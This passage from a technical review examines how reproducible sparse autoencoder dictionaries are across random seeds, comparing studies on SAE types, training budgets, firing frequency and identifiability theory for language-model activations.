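| JumpReLU | 29 | 0.841 | 4.9% | 62.4% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

Song and colleagues found the opposite. They trained seven types of SAE on 500 million tokens each and compared dictionaries from different seeds using PW-MCC, the mean cosine similarity of decoder vectors matched one-to-one. The SAEs trained on Pythia-160M had 16,384 latents and used three seeds, while those trained on Gemma-2-2B had 65,536 latents and used two. The table shows five of the seven types. A Gated SAE uses a separate part of its encoder to decide which latents fire.

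| SAE type | Pythia-160M, layer 8 | Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| BatchTopK | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Gated | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| JumpReLU | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| ReLU | 0.47 | 0.57 |

Song and colleagues present the TopK scores as evidence that high consistency is attainable, while Paulo and Belrose are more pessimistic. The conflict is easy to miss in Song and colleagues' paper because they cite the 30% overlap as a result for "Standard SAEs", their name for ReLU SAEs, but Paulo and Belrose measured it on TopK SAEs.

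The choice of measure may explain some of the gap between these results, but not all of it. Song and colleagues average similarities, while the other two groups count latents above a threshold. Song and colleagues' mean of 0.47, with no negative terms, allows at most about 68% of latents to have a match above 0.7. In the sparser of Gerasimov and colleagues' ReLU settings, 81% of latents had a match above 0.7 in at least 95% of the other runs. The two groups' ReLU dictionaries therefore differ in reproducibility under either measure.

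Latents that rarely or never fire are a better explanation. Song and colleagues note that their ReLU SAEs had many of these, and that the similarity scores had a peak at zero. They also found dead latents in the JumpReLU SAEs on Pythia-160M, the model on which JumpReLU did much worse. Gerasimov and colleagues, by contrast, describe an extra loss term that gives dead latents a training signal. Suppose that live ReLU latents matched as well as the TopK ones, at 0.82, and that dead ones matched only at the chance level of about 0.14. Roughly half of the dictionary would then have to be dead to give a mean of 0.47. That is a lot, but not implausible for a ReLU SAE. In one that Braun and colleagues examined, only about 26,000 of the 46,080 latents were alive.

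The choice of settings also favours TopK somewhat. For each type of SAE, Song and colleagues tried several levels of sparsity and kept the one with the highest PW-MCC. On Pythia-160M, the best TopK SAE had a $k$ of 20, the smallest they tried, and a small $k$ goes with high stability on GPT-2 as well. The best ReLU SAE had the strongest penalty they tried, so a stronger penalty might have raised its score further. This method shows the highest consistency each type reached at the settings tried, not how the types compare at equal sparsity or equal reconstruction quality.

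On GPT-2, the ReLU SAE has more stable latents than the TopK SAE at both similar sparsity and similar explained variance. With just over 60 latents firing per token, 81% of ReLU latents are stable against 52% for TopK, but ReLU explains only 83% of the variance and TopK explains 89%. When the two explain nearly equal variance (85.6% for ReLU and 86.2% for TopK), ReLU has 76% stable latents against 62%, but it needs 91 latents per token where TopK needs 32. Poorer reconstruction therefore accounts for only part of ReLU's advantage, and a researcher who wants the more reproducible dictionary has to give up either accuracy or sparsity. JumpReLU offers a compromise. At an explained variance of 90.2%, it has 60% stable latents against 50% for TopK, and it uses 93 latents per token instead of 80.

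The choice of model is another confound, because the results in favour of ReLU come from GPT-2, while Song and colleagues worked on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. Most likely, ReLU latents are highly reproducible as long as they stay alive, and many of those in Song and colleagues' SAEs died. Training both types of SAE on the same model and scoring the living latents separately would test this directly.

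### Frequent latents agree more, with exceptions

Some latents fire on a few tokens in a million and others on a large share of all text. Song and colleagues grouped matched pairs of latents from their TopK SAE on Pythia-160M by firing frequency. Mean similarity rose from 0.51 in the rarest group to 0.96 in the most frequent.

| Firings per million tokens | Number of latents | Mean similarity |
|---|---|---|
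| 0.1 to 2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
| 2.4 to 54 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
| 54 to 1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
| 1,200 to 26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
| 26,700 to 592,200 | 33 | 0.96 |

The striking results at the two ends of this table involve few latents. When each latent's shortfall from a perfect match is added up, the middle group accounts for about 60% of the total disagreement and the rarest group for about 2%. Leaving out that rarest group would therefore hardly change the overall score.

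Song and colleagues' measure of frequency may also exaggerate the trend. They assign each pair the frequency of its less active latent. One-to-one matching gives every latent a partner, so a fairly frequent latent with no real counterpart can be paired with a leftover rare one. That pair then lowers the average of a rare group, even though one latent in the pair isn't rare.

Other results support the same conclusion less clearly. In the 96-run experiment, unstable latents fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. But a latent that fires on 0.18% of tokens still had about 1.8 million examples in a budget of 1 billion tokens.

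Paulo and Belrose found that the most frequent latents in their base SAE had counterparts in all eight others, and the least frequent had none. Between these extremes, a significant number of unmatched latents fired more often than the typical latent with a counterpart in every run, and over part of the range frequency fell as similarity rose. Firing rate is therefore a useful hint about whether a feature would reappear in another run, but training another SAE is a better test.

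### When the data changes as well

Most of the percentages so far come from SAEs trained on the same tokens in the same order, which favours agreement. Two laboratories working independently would use different seeds and shuffle the data differently, so their dictionaries might well agree less than the fixed-order studies report.

Changing the training text tends to change a dictionary more than changing the seed does. The overlap is especially low when one dictionary is trained on a narrow collection, such as simple children's stories, and the other on general web text, presumably because a dictionary is unlikely to learn features for material that rarely appears in its training text. The source of the text may also affect how well seeds agree. Gerasimov and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Cho and colleagues, who found better agreement between seeds after training on text that the language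 model had written itself. Cho and colleagues argue that text from outside sources can be partly unfamiliar to the model.

Paulo and Belrose used a different text collection for each of their four language models: the Pile for Pythia, OpenWebText for GPT-2, RedPajama for Llama and FineWeb-Edu for SmolLM. If dictionaries trained with different seeds overlap more for one model than for another, the difference could come from the model or from the text.

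### Why one seed per release is a problem

Most people who work with SAEs download them, usually with one dictionary for each layer and setting. Every SAE in Gemma Scope reportedly started from the same seed, so someone who finds an interesting feature there can't use Gemma Scope to check whether it also appears with a different seed.

Even one extra run with a different seed would help, because comparing tens of thousands of latents between two runs gives a good estimate of the share that reappears, though not of any one latent's stability. Paulo and Belrose published all of their trained SAEs and the matching code, so other researchers can apply their own definitions of a match to the same dictionaries.

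The main obstacle to comparing dictionaries across seeds is the computation needed to train the SAEs and match their latents. EleutherAI reported that one-to-one matching of two SAEs with 131,000 latents took eight hours and more than 300 gigabytes of memory, and the running time grows with the cube of the width. Nearest-neighbour matching takes much less time and memory.

### A model of hospital records

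Seed dependence also occurs outside language models. In *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations*, Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath (2026) trained TopK SAEs on a model with 14.5 million parameters that predicts the next event in a patient's record, such as a test result or a prescription. The SAEs had 3,072 latents for 384-dimensional activations, and 16 latents could fire on each input. Across three seeds, only 21% of features reappeared at a cosine similarity threshold of 0.7.

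Sainsbury and colleagues suggest that the figure is below the 30% for Llama because their model is smaller and has a narrower vocabulary. The explanation based on model size is doubtful, since Paulo and Belrose found more overlap in smaller models. A dictionary of only 3,072 latents with a small $k$ should also, if anything, have been easier to reproduce. The two figures may not be comparable, because a count over three seeds can be stricter than a count over two.

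The strongest single predictor of death was a feature that fired mainly on high levels of troponin, a marker of heart damage, together with raised white blood cell counts. A clinician could easily take this feature for a discovery about patients, but Sainsbury and colleagues warn against treating individual features as robust biomarkers, because the features behind the overall predictions varied from seed to seed.

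## Does longer training make dictionaries agree?

Dictionaries trained from different seeds become more alike with longer training, even long after reconstruction has stopped improving. But in the longest experiment so far, which used up to 10 billion tokens, about 8% of latents still had almost no counterpart in other runs.

Disagreement between seeds therefore has two sources. Some of it comes from undertraining, where the runs are moving towards similar features but haven't reached them yet, and training on more tokens reduces it. The rest remains however many tokens are used. If two dictionaries share only 40% of their latents, longer training will remove most of the disagreement only if undertraining is the main source.

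A direct way to tell how much disagreement comes from undertraining is to train SAEs with different seeds at a series of budgets and plot their disagreement against budget. The disagreement that disappears with longer training was due to undertraining, and the level at which the curve flattens is the disagreement that remains. The main experiments on training budget follow this design to different degrees.

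| Study | Language model | Comparison | Budgets (tokens) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | Different seeds, new runs for each budget | 10 million to 10 billion | Unstable share levels off near 8% |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70M | Different seeds, checkpoints of the same runs | 50 million to 1 billion | Stable share rises to 64% at k = 64 |
| Li | Pythia-70M | Different seeds and data orders, checkpoints of the same runs | 1 million to 200 million | Matches above 0.9 rise to 20% |
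| Ghosh and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | Short runs against one run of 500 million | 5 million to 50 million | Shared latents rise from 2% to 29% (BatchTopK) |

### Different seeds at growing budgets

Lim and colleagues trained three SAEs with different seeds for each of three values of $k$ and saved each one at six points between 50 million and 1 billion tokens, or about 1,500 to 30,500 updates at 32,768 tokens per batch. They called a latent stable if its decoder vector had a match of at least 0.7 in both of the other seeds. At $k = 64$ and $k = 128$, the stable share rose slowly, then steeply, then slowly again, reaching 64% and 56% by the end. At $k = 256$, where most latents hardly ever fired, it stayed near zero and finished at 3%.

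Undertraining caused much of the early disagreement. Among latents that fired often enough to analyse and matched in both other seeds or in neither, the stable share (those matched in both) rose from 15% at 50 million tokens to 76% at 1 billion. The unmatched share fell from 85% to 24%, so longer training removed roughly 70% of the disagreement in this group. This is only an estimate, because the group does not contain the same latents at both budgets.

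Latents that stabilize early also seem to differ from those that stabilize later. Lim and colleagues built a classifier that predicts from a single run which latents are stable. When they fitted it at 50 million tokens and applied it at 1 billion, it scored 0.70, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A classifier fitted at 1 billion scored 0.87. A short pilot run is therefore a poor guide to which features a long run will reproduce.

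Gerasimov and colleagues covered a much wider range of budgets, using GPT-2 SAEs with 16,384 latents and $k = 64$. The share of unstable latents, which reappear in at most 5% of other runs, fell early and then levelled off at about 8%. The share of stable latents kept rising, but by less with each increase in budget.

At 1 billion tokens, two measurements of what looks like the same setup gave unstable shares of 9.8% and 8.0%. Using ten times as much data changed the share by no more than this 1.8-percentage-point difference. A very slow decline is still possible, but even if the unstable share fell by two percentage points with every tenfold increase in data, it would be about 6% at 100 billion tokens.

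The 8% of latents counted as unstable are only part of the remaining disagreement, because a latent that appears in half of the other runs doesn't count as unstable. At 1 billion tokens, about 38% of latents fell between the stable and unstable cut-offs. The stable share kept growing while the unstable share stayed flat, so the later gains must have come from this middle group.

The two studies agree better than their definitions of stability suggest. Lim and colleagues' rule is fairly easy to pass because a latent has only two other seeds to match. A latent with a reappearance probability of 0.7 passes it 49% of the time, but would almost never meet Gerasimov and colleagues' threshold of reappearing in 95% of 95 other runs. By the easier rule, roughly two thirds of the latents in Gerasimov and colleagues' 1-billion-token dictionaries would be stable, close to the 64% that Lim and colleagues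 found with the same $k$.

Gerasimov and colleagues trained new SAEs for each budget, while Li used checkpoints, and this difference could affect the results. Many training recipes lower the learning rate towards the end of a run, which lets the vectors settle. A checkpoint from the middle of such a run can be noisier than a finished run of the same length, so a curve made from checkpoints can understate agreement at the smaller budgets. Li avoided this problem by keeping the learning rate constant after a short warm-up, which makes each checkpoint equivalent to a finished run under the same recipe. However, none of Li's runs had a final phase in which the vectors could settle.

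### One long run as the reference

Ghosh and colleagues tested how closely an SAE trained on less data matches one trained on 500 million tokens. They streamed text through the language model, collected the activations in buffers, and kept 1%, 5%, 10% or all of each buffer. The shorter runs therefore trained on a subset of the reference run's data. The table shows the percentage of latents shared with the reference at the usual threshold of 0.7.

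| Language model | SAE type | 5 million | 25 million | 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | ReLU | 28.4% | 41.1% | 47.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 2.2% | 16.9% | 28.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | ReLU | 18.6% | 25.2% | 29.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | BatchTopK | 1.1% | 8.8% | 18.2% |
| Pythia-160M | ReLU | 23.5% | 29.1% | 32.2% |
| Pythia-160M | BatchTopK | 1.7% | 8.4% | 14.9% |

The shared fraction rises with longer training in every row, and it shows no sign of levelling off in the BatchTopK rows. Many latents that miss the 0.7 threshold still match partially. For BatchTopK on Qwen3-8B at 50 million tokens, lowering the threshold to 0.5 raises the shared fraction from 18% to 49%.

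These percentages are hard to interpret without knowing the overlap between two separate runs of 500 million tokens, which would be the ceiling. Ghosh and colleagues compare against a single reference run. The 50-million-token BatchTopK SAE's 29% overlap on Gemma-2-2B would be most of the possible agreement if two full runs shared 35% of their latents, but less than a third of it if they shared 90%.

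### Runs that share their starting weights

Ghosh and colleagues' short runs and reference runs also probably started from the same weights. In two of their three examples of matched ReLU latents, the latent has the same number in both SAEs (2782 and 1507). If the starting weights were independent, the numbering would be arbitrary, and each pair would have less than a one in 16,000 chance of sharing a number. If the runs shared their starting weights, the table measures how close a short run gets to the endpoint of a longer run from the same start. SAEs trained from different seeds would probably agree less.

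Li's experiment shows how much shared starting weights can matter. Two of the eight runs differed only in data order, while the other six also had different starting weights. Li counted a latent as matched if its decoder vector had an absolute cosine similarity above 0.9 with one in the other SAE, a much stricter threshold than the usual 0.7.

The matched share between runs with different seeds rose with training and reached 19.8% at 200 million activations. The two runs with a common start were identical before training and then drifted apart, so their matched share fell, reaching 30.0% at 200 million activations. The common start therefore still raised the matched share by about ten percentage points at the end of training.

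Neither figure is a good estimate of where overlap would settle. If the starting weights eventually stopped mattering, the two curves would meet, perhaps between 20% and 30%, or higher if the rising curve kept climbing. Li's results do show that overlap between runs with the same start can't measure convergence without a comparison to runs with different starts, because training can raise one overlap while lowering the other.

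Starting both runs from the same weights could also explain part of the gap between ReLU and BatchTopK in Ghosh and colleagues' results. A ReLU latent that never fires gets no training signal from the reconstruction error, so it keeps its starting vectors. If it never fires in either run, its two copies match perfectly without having learned anything. On Qwen3-8B at 5 million tokens, about a third of latents pass a threshold of 0.3 for both SAE types. Of these, 56% of the ReLU latents also pass 0.7, compared with 3% of the BatchTopK latents. Latents that kept their starting vectors would produce near-identical pairs like these, but so would ReLU SAEs that learn their most common features quickly. Counting only the latents that fire in both runs would show which explanation is right.

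### Why a flat loss curve cannot tell the two sources apart

The loss curve can look flat while a large part of the dictionary is still changing, because reconstruction error is an average over all tokens and a rare feature has very little effect on it. Suppose a latent fires on one token in 10,000 and accounts for 5% of the activation variance on those tokens. It contributes 0.0005% of the total variance. Even if 1,000 such latents were all wrong, explained variance would fall by only half a percentage point.

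Liu measured how agreement between seeds changes with training in a small network trained on arithmetic modulo 113. The SAE's reconstruction loss stopped improving by the 20th pass through the data, but the similarity between seeds kept rising for more than 1,000 passes and approached 0.73. Random dictionaries of the same dimensions score about 0.30. A researcher who stopped training when the loss levelled off would have missed most of the possible gain in agreement.

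*Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* (also titled *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders*) describes the same problem in SAEs trained on stored activations with limited compute. Reconstruction could look converged while the similarity between decoder vectors was within 1.5% of the score for random dictionaries. Longer training raised decoder similarity, but agreement on when latents fire and what they do improved more slowly. Training until decoder similarity levels off might therefore not be long enough for someone who wants two latents to behave alike.

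In those examples, more training would have helped. The loss can also be flat because several different dictionaries are equally good, and then it wouldn't. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves this for a very simple case. Suppose every activation lies on one line, so that $x = a\,v$ for a fixed unit vector $v$ and a varying number $a$. An SAE can rebuild these activations with one latent for $v$ and another for $-v$. It can also use a pair of tilted vectors,

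$$d_+ = \cos\theta\,v + \sin\theta\,u, \qquad d_- = \cos\theta\,v - \sin\theta\,u,$$

where $u$ is any unit vector perpendicular to $v$. When both latents fire equally, the sideways parts cancel:

$$\frac{a}{2\cos\theta}\,(d_+ + d_-) = a\,v.$$

This covers positive values of $a$, and the opposites of the two vectors cover negative values. Another run could tilt its vectors along a third direction $u'$, perpendicular to both $v$ and $u$. The cosine between a vector from one run and a vector from the other has absolute value $\cos^2\theta$, which is only 0.03 at a tilt of 80 degrees. Both SAEs have zero error, so the loss would not make their vectors more similar.

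Real activations don't lie on a single line, and the construction needs at least two latents that can fire at once. The older ReLU loss would also be lower for the untilted solution, because the tilted pair has larger total activations and so a larger sparsity penalty. A plain TopK loss is the same for both solutions as long as the number of firing latents stays within $k$.

Low reconstruction error is also weak evidence that an SAE has found the right features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes SAEs that explained 71% of the variance in artificial data but recovered only 9% of its known features. Reconstruction loss is a useful check that training hasn't failed, but a researcher needs at least two seeds and more than one training budget to tell whether the features have settled.

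### More data or more updates?

A larger training budget usually means more distinct activations and more updates. Either could make dictionaries agree more, and most of the experiments change both at once.

In Liu's network, agreement kept rising over more than 1,000 passes through the same data, so repetition alone was enough to increase it. But Li's SAEs showed almost no agreement after about 2,700 passes through 12,288 distinct activations.

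The two results are probably compatible. If the arithmetic task takes pairs of numbers, as such tasks usually do, it has only 12,769 possible inputs, so repeated passes can cover all of them. A similar number of activations from a language model is a tiny sample of what it can represent, and different SAEs can fit that sample in different ways. The measures also differ, because Liu averages cosines and Li counts only matches above 0.9. Still, agreement seems to require enough updates on data that cover most of what the model represents, and extra passes don't seem to make up for missing data.

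Ghosh and colleagues intended to isolate the effect of data. They say they kept the number of optimisation steps fixed across budgets, but also that they used each selected activation once, in batches of 2,048. These statements conflict, because one pass over 500 million activations takes about 244,000 steps, while one pass over 5 million takes about 2,400.

The ReLU runs were meant to increase the sparsity penalty gradually over the first 5,000 steps, so a 2,400-step run would have ended at about half the full penalty. In the paper's tables, halving the strongest penalty in the full-length runs on Gemma-2-2B with 16,384 latents raises the number of latents that fire per token from 84 to 271. But the 5-million-token SAE with the strongest penalty had 83 latents firing per token, almost the same as the 84 in the full-length run. It therefore seems to have reached the full penalty, which would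 require either more than 2,400 steps or a shorter warm-up.

If the number of training steps was fixed, the rise from 2% to 29% shows the value of more data. If it grew with the budget, the short runs may have stopped too soon, and repeating their data a few times might have closed some of the gap. The practical advice would differ, because collecting new activations requires running the language model again, while training longer on stored activations doesn't require that.

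### Benchmark scores that rise and fall

Benchmark scores are no better than the loss at showing whether features have settled, because many scores don't rise or fall steadily as the training budget grows. The table shows Ghosh and colleagues' results for one BatchTopK SAE configuration on Gemma-2-2B, with 16,384 latents and $k = 80$. Higher is better in every row.

| Score | 5 million | 25 million | 50 million | 500 million |
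|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preservation of next-word predictions | 0.979 | 0.985 | 0.985 | 0.987 |
| Concept detection with one latent | 0.732 | 0.787 | 0.729 | 0.765 |
| Freedom from absorption | 0.947 | 0.928 | 0.950 | 0.907 |
| Accuracy of labels | 0.815 | 0.833 | 0.835 | 0.821 |
| Removal of spurious correlations | 0.352 | 0.366 | 0.356 | 0.354 |
| Editing one attribute without changing others | 0.555 | 0.540 | 0.578 | 0.573 |
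| Removal of knowledge | 0.041 | 0.101 | 0.024 | 0.065 |

Every score except the first falls at some point as the budget grows. The third row measures absorption, which happens when a latent for a general concept fails to activate on some examples because a more specific latent covers them. The fifth row tests whether suppressing a few latents can stop a classifier from relying on a misleading cue.

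Each figure in this table comes from a single SAE, so some of the variation is probably chance. For example, concept detection rises by 0.055, falls by 0.058 and rises again by 0.036. One seed per budget is not enough to tell whether the 25-million-token SAE was better because of its budget or by chance.

Ghosh and colleagues also compared the budgets across all their configurations on Gemma-2-2B, which gives more reliable results. Apart from reconstruction, the clearest trend for ReLU SAEs is that absorption gets worse with more training. SAEs trained on 5 million tokens scored 0.098 higher on freedom from absorption than the references trained on 500 million. The difference shrank to 0.053 at 25 million tokens and 0.030 at 50 million, and all three differences were highly significant. On concept detection, the ReLU references scored 0.018 higher than the 5-million-token SAEs, while the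 BatchTopK references scored slightly lower than their 5-million-token counterparts.

Other differences deserve less weight. The comparison with the references involved 48 significance tests, of which two or three would fall below the usual 5% threshold by chance alone. The BatchTopK tests also used only four configurations.

Longer training can occasionally lower a score substantially. In one BatchTopK SAE on Qwen3-8B, the score for removing spurious correlations was 0.27 at 5 million tokens, 0.21 at both 25 and 50 million, and −0.01 at 500 million. Anyone choosing a budget by this score would pick the shortest run, even though only about 1% of latents in Qwen3-8B's BatchTopK dictionary matched the long run at that budget.

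Stable benchmark scores can also be misleading. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* compared ordinary SAEs with versions whose feature directions or firing patterns were held to random values. The restricted SAEs scored almost as well on the interpretability of their features (0.87 against 0.90) and on concept detection (0.69 against 0.72), and slightly better on editing the model's behaviour (0.73 against 0.72). If a dictionary with random parts can score this well, so can one from a short training run whose features are far from settled.

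### How much is left after long training?

The plateau that Gerasimov and colleagues found is the best evidence that some disagreement persists however long dictionaries are trained, but it comes from one layer of GPT-2 at one width and one $k$. Paulo and Belrose found that dictionaries trained from different seeds on Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features, but a single overlap figure doesn't show how much of the disagreement longer training would remove.

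Undertraining probably accounts for more of the disagreement between wide dictionaries than between narrow ones, because wide dictionaries usually get fewer tokens per latent. In Li's experiment, SAEs with 2,048 latents reached 31% overlap after 101 million activations (about 49,000 per latent), while those with 16,384 latents had reached only 20% after 200 million (about 12,000 per latent).

Liu tested the effect of width on Pythia-410M, using dictionaries 1.3 to 10 times as wide as the effective number of dimensions in the activations. In shorter training, agreement seemed to depend on exceeding a certain width. With enough training, that threshold disappeared, and every width reached a similarity 4.3 to 4.7 times the score for random dictionaries. The apparent effect of width was therefore due to undertraining. In a space of 1,024 dimensions, these similarities imply a mean cosine of very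 roughly 0.5, so the dictionaries were still far from identical.

Tokens per latent can't explain all the differences in stability, however. In Gerasimov and colleagues' sweep, the widest Pythia-160M dictionaries all had about 15,000 tokens per latent, yet 47% of latents were unstable at layer 7 and only 5% at layer 4. Training the widest layer-7 dictionaries for longer would show whether the 47% falls.

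The same uncertainty applies to the near-zero stable share that Lim and colleagues found at $k = 256$. Since the curves for smaller $k$ began with a slow phase, a flat curve up to 1 billion tokens could mean the rise comes later. It could also mean that most of the dictionary has stopped learning, in which case extra tokens would barely raise the stable share.

Theory gives reasons to expect some disagreement between runs at any training budget. Ghosh and colleagues prove that more data brings two runs to the same dictionary under several conditions, including that the training objective has only one best dictionary. *Feature Recovery Requires Structured Event Regimes in Sparse Reconstruction* argues that this condition can fail. In a simplified model of activations, the objective can favour merging two features into one latent or splitting one feature across several, even with unlimited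 data. Runs with different seeds can also merge or split features differently, because the features an SAE learns first change what is left for the other latents to explain.

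## Why do well-trained dictionaries still disagree?

Two dictionaries are equivalent if one is a reordered or rescaled copy of the other. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) lists reordering and rescaling as the exact symmetries of an SAE. If the data and the loss determined everything else about the best dictionary, and training always found it, different seeds would produce equivalent dictionaries. At least one of these conditions fails in practice.

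### When does only one dictionary fit the data?

Song and colleagues rely on a uniqueness theorem from the older field of sparse dictionary learning. Let $A$ be a dictionary of $d$ decoder vectors, and let $f$ be a list of latent values with at most $k$ nonzero entries. The dictionary satisfies the spark condition if

$$Af = Af' \quad\text{implies}\quad f = f'$$

for any two such lists. In other words, no activation has two different decompositions into at most $k$ latents. An equivalent requirement is that any $2k$ decoder vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. A space with $m$ dimensions has room for only $m$ independent vectors, so the condition can't hold if $2k$ is greater than $m$.

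Lim and colleagues used activations with 512 dimensions, so the condition can hold only up to $k = 256$. At that value, they found almost no stable latents. Dead latents were only part of the reason, because only about 16% of the live ones were stable. The match with the theory could be a coincidence, since they tried only three values of $k$.

The theorem itself concerns a particular set of

$$n = k\binom{d}{k}^2$$

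sparse lists. Suppose that two dictionaries satisfy the spark condition and that both exactly rebuild the activations these lists produce, using at most $k$ latents each time. Then the dictionaries are identical up to order and scale.

Song and colleagues argue that TopK training pushes an SAE towards these conditions because it lets only $k$ latents fire, reduces the error, and encourages the encoder to recover the latent values that produced an activation. If the encoder always recovered them, the spark condition would follow. But real SAEs never reach zero error. The TopK SAEs on GPT-2 with $k = 64$ left about 11% of the variance unexplained. Training also covers only the combinations of latents that occur in the data, while the spark condition applies to every possible combination.

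In a test of this idea on artificial data with 16 known features in 8 dimensions, three of them active at a time, TopK SAEs matched the true features with a mean cosine similarity of 0.97, against 0.63 for ReLU SAEs. In so few dimensions, 16 random directions would score roughly 0.6, so the ReLU SAEs may have recovered almost none of the true features.

The theorem does not account for TopK's success in this test, which used 50,000 data points. There are 560 ways to choose 3 features out of 16, so the theorem's guarantee requires $3 \times 560^2 = 940{,}800$ points. That number is sufficient, but far fewer may be enough. The theorem also offers no guarantee at realistic sizes. For the dictionary that Song and colleagues trained on Pythia-160M, with 16,384 latents and $k = 20$, the formula gives about $10^{133}$ activations, while they used 500 million.

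### A theorem about what more data can do

Ghosh and colleagues compare an SAE trained on a full sample with one trained on a random fraction of it. They prove that, under four assumptions, the distance between the two dictionaries shrinks to zero as the sample grows.

| Assumption | What it requires | Is it plausible for real SAEs? |
|---|---|---|
| Common objective | Both runs minimise the same loss over the same distribution of activations | Yes, if only the seed or the size of a random sample differs |
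| Statistical consistency | The loss on the sample approaches the loss on unlimited data, for all possible dictionaries at once | Reasonable for large random samples |
| Optimisation consistency | Training gets ever closer to the lowest loss possible on its data | Doubtful, because gradient descent can get stuck |
| Identifiability | All the best dictionaries are the same up to order, and any clearly different one has a clearly higher loss | The most doubtful |

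The argument is short. Let $R$ be the loss on unlimited data and $R^\star$ its lowest possible value. Let $a$ be the largest gap between the sample loss and $R$, and let $\eta$ be the amount by which training misses the lowest sample loss. A trained SAE $\hat\theta$ then satisfies

$$R(\hat\theta) \le R^\star + 2a + \eta.$$

By the last assumption, any dictionary at least $\varepsilon$ away from the best one has a loss at least $\Delta(\varepsilon)$ above the minimum. Once $2a + \eta$ falls below $\Delta(\varepsilon)$, the trained dictionary must be less than $\varepsilon$ away from the best one. This holds for both runs, so their dictionaries must also be close to each other. The bound doesn't depend on the starting weights, so this is true even when the two runs use different seeds.

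The argument depends mainly on identifiability, and assuming identifiability is close to assuming the conclusion. Even where it holds, the margin $\Delta(\varepsilon)$ may be tiny. Rare features barely affect the loss, so a run may need an enormous amount of data to rule out a dictionary that gets them wrong.

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) gives conditions that are easier to check. Decoder vectors need to be nearly perpendicular only within the combinations of latents that actually fire, not within every possible combination. If reconstruction error is also low and the latents fire in sufficiently varied combinations, two SAEs must have nearly the same dictionary and latent values. This guarantee weakens as reconstruction error grows.

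They also prove that, for some dictionaries, two encoders can share the same dictionary and reconstruct equally well while different latents fire on the same input. In their TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M, matched decoder vectors had a mean similarity of 0.81 across seeds, but the sets of latents that fired on a token overlapped by only 0.40 (intersection divided by union). With 40 latents firing per token, that is about 23 in common.

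### Getting stuck

Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps, so it can stop at a local optimum, a dictionary that no small step improves even if a very different one would be better. For example, two latents might share one common feature while a single latent covers two rarer ones. To fix this, one of the two latents sharing the common feature would have to switch to a rarer one, which could raise the loss before lowering it. Different starting weights can lead to different local optima.

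A local optimum is hard to tell apart from a tie between equally good dictionaries. Nelson and colleagues came close to separating them with artificial data built from 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions. Ordinary TopK SAEs with 4,096 latents agreed across seeds with a mean similarity of only 0.61. The artificial features could have positive or negative values, but ordinary latents take only positive ones, so an SAE would have needed two latents for each feature. This mismatch, rather than local optima, was the main reason for the disagreement. Allowing negative values raised the agreement to 0.94. An SAE that also refined its choice of latents over several steps reached 0.999 with almost no reconstruction error, so training found the true dictionary from different seeds once the SAE could represent it.

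On Pythia-160M, this most flexible version had the lowest reconstruction error of the four SAEs compared, but also the lowest agreement, at 0.80. Nelson and colleagues conclude that optimisation is the main remaining barrier. That follows only if Pythia-160M's activations have a single best dictionary, as the artificial data did. If they have several, a more flexible SAE could find a different one each time. Li's eight runs are consistent with either explanation, since they explained almost exactly the same share of variance with largely different latents.

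### Too many latents or too few

An SAE can have too few or too many latents for the data, and nobody knows the right number for a language model. Song and colleagues tested both cases on artificial data with eight features active at a time.

| True features | Latents | Agreement with the truth | Agreement between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 160 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 800 | 80 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

With twice as many latents as true features, the SAEs found nearly every true feature but still differed from each other. Song and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity about which latents represent a feature when several could. Part of the gap also comes from the scoring, because agreement with the truth is averaged over the 80 latents that match a true feature, while agreement between runs is averaged over all 160. If the 80 matching latents average about 0.9 agreement across runs, the other 80 must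 average about 0.64. A researcher who could pick out the 80 matching latents would have a fairly reproducible dictionary, but real data has no list of true features to match against.

Both scores fall when there are ten times as many features as latents. All the features were equally common in this test, so nothing in the data favoured one set of 80 over another.

Language models probably have more features than an SAE has latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built a larger artificial test of this case, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. They made some features tend to occur together, arranged others in hierarchies, and trained SAEs with 4,096 latents on 200 million samples. They then scored each latent on how well it detected its closest true feature, using F1, which combines the share of the latent's activations that are correct with the share of the feature's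 occurrences that it detects. The best SAE type averaged about 0.88. Simple classifiers trained on the true labels reached 0.97, so the activations contained information that the latents missed.

One cause is that a narrow SAE can lower its error by mixing several features into one latent, especially if those features often occur together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that stronger correlations between features raised explained variance while slightly lowering F1. They compared SAEs with the true features rather than with each other, so the experiment doesn't show how much mixing contributes to disagreement between seeds. Average scores barely changed across five seeds, but two runs can make the same number of mistakes on different features.

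### Rare features receive little room

Features in language are far from equally common. To imitate this, Song and colleagues divided 800 artificial features into ten groups of 80 and made some groups much more frequent than others. They then trained SAEs with only 80 latents and counted how many went to each group. If group $i$ occurs with probability $p_i$, its share was close to

$$\frac{p_i^{1.4}}{\sum_j p_j^{1.4}}.$$

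An exponent of 1 would give each group latents in proportion to its frequency, so an exponent of 1.4 gives common features more than a proportional share. When frequency is inversely proportional to rank, the most common group occurs ten times as often as the rarest and gets about 25 times as many latents. By the formula, the most common group gets about 38 of the 80 latents, while the rarest gets one or two for its 80 features.

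A single dictionary can therefore have enough latents for common features but too few for rare ones. The most common features may even have more than enough, which brings back the ambiguity of surplus latents. In a larger version with 400,000 features and 1,000 latents, matched pairs that fired more often were also more similar across runs, as in real dictionaries.

### Features that share a small space

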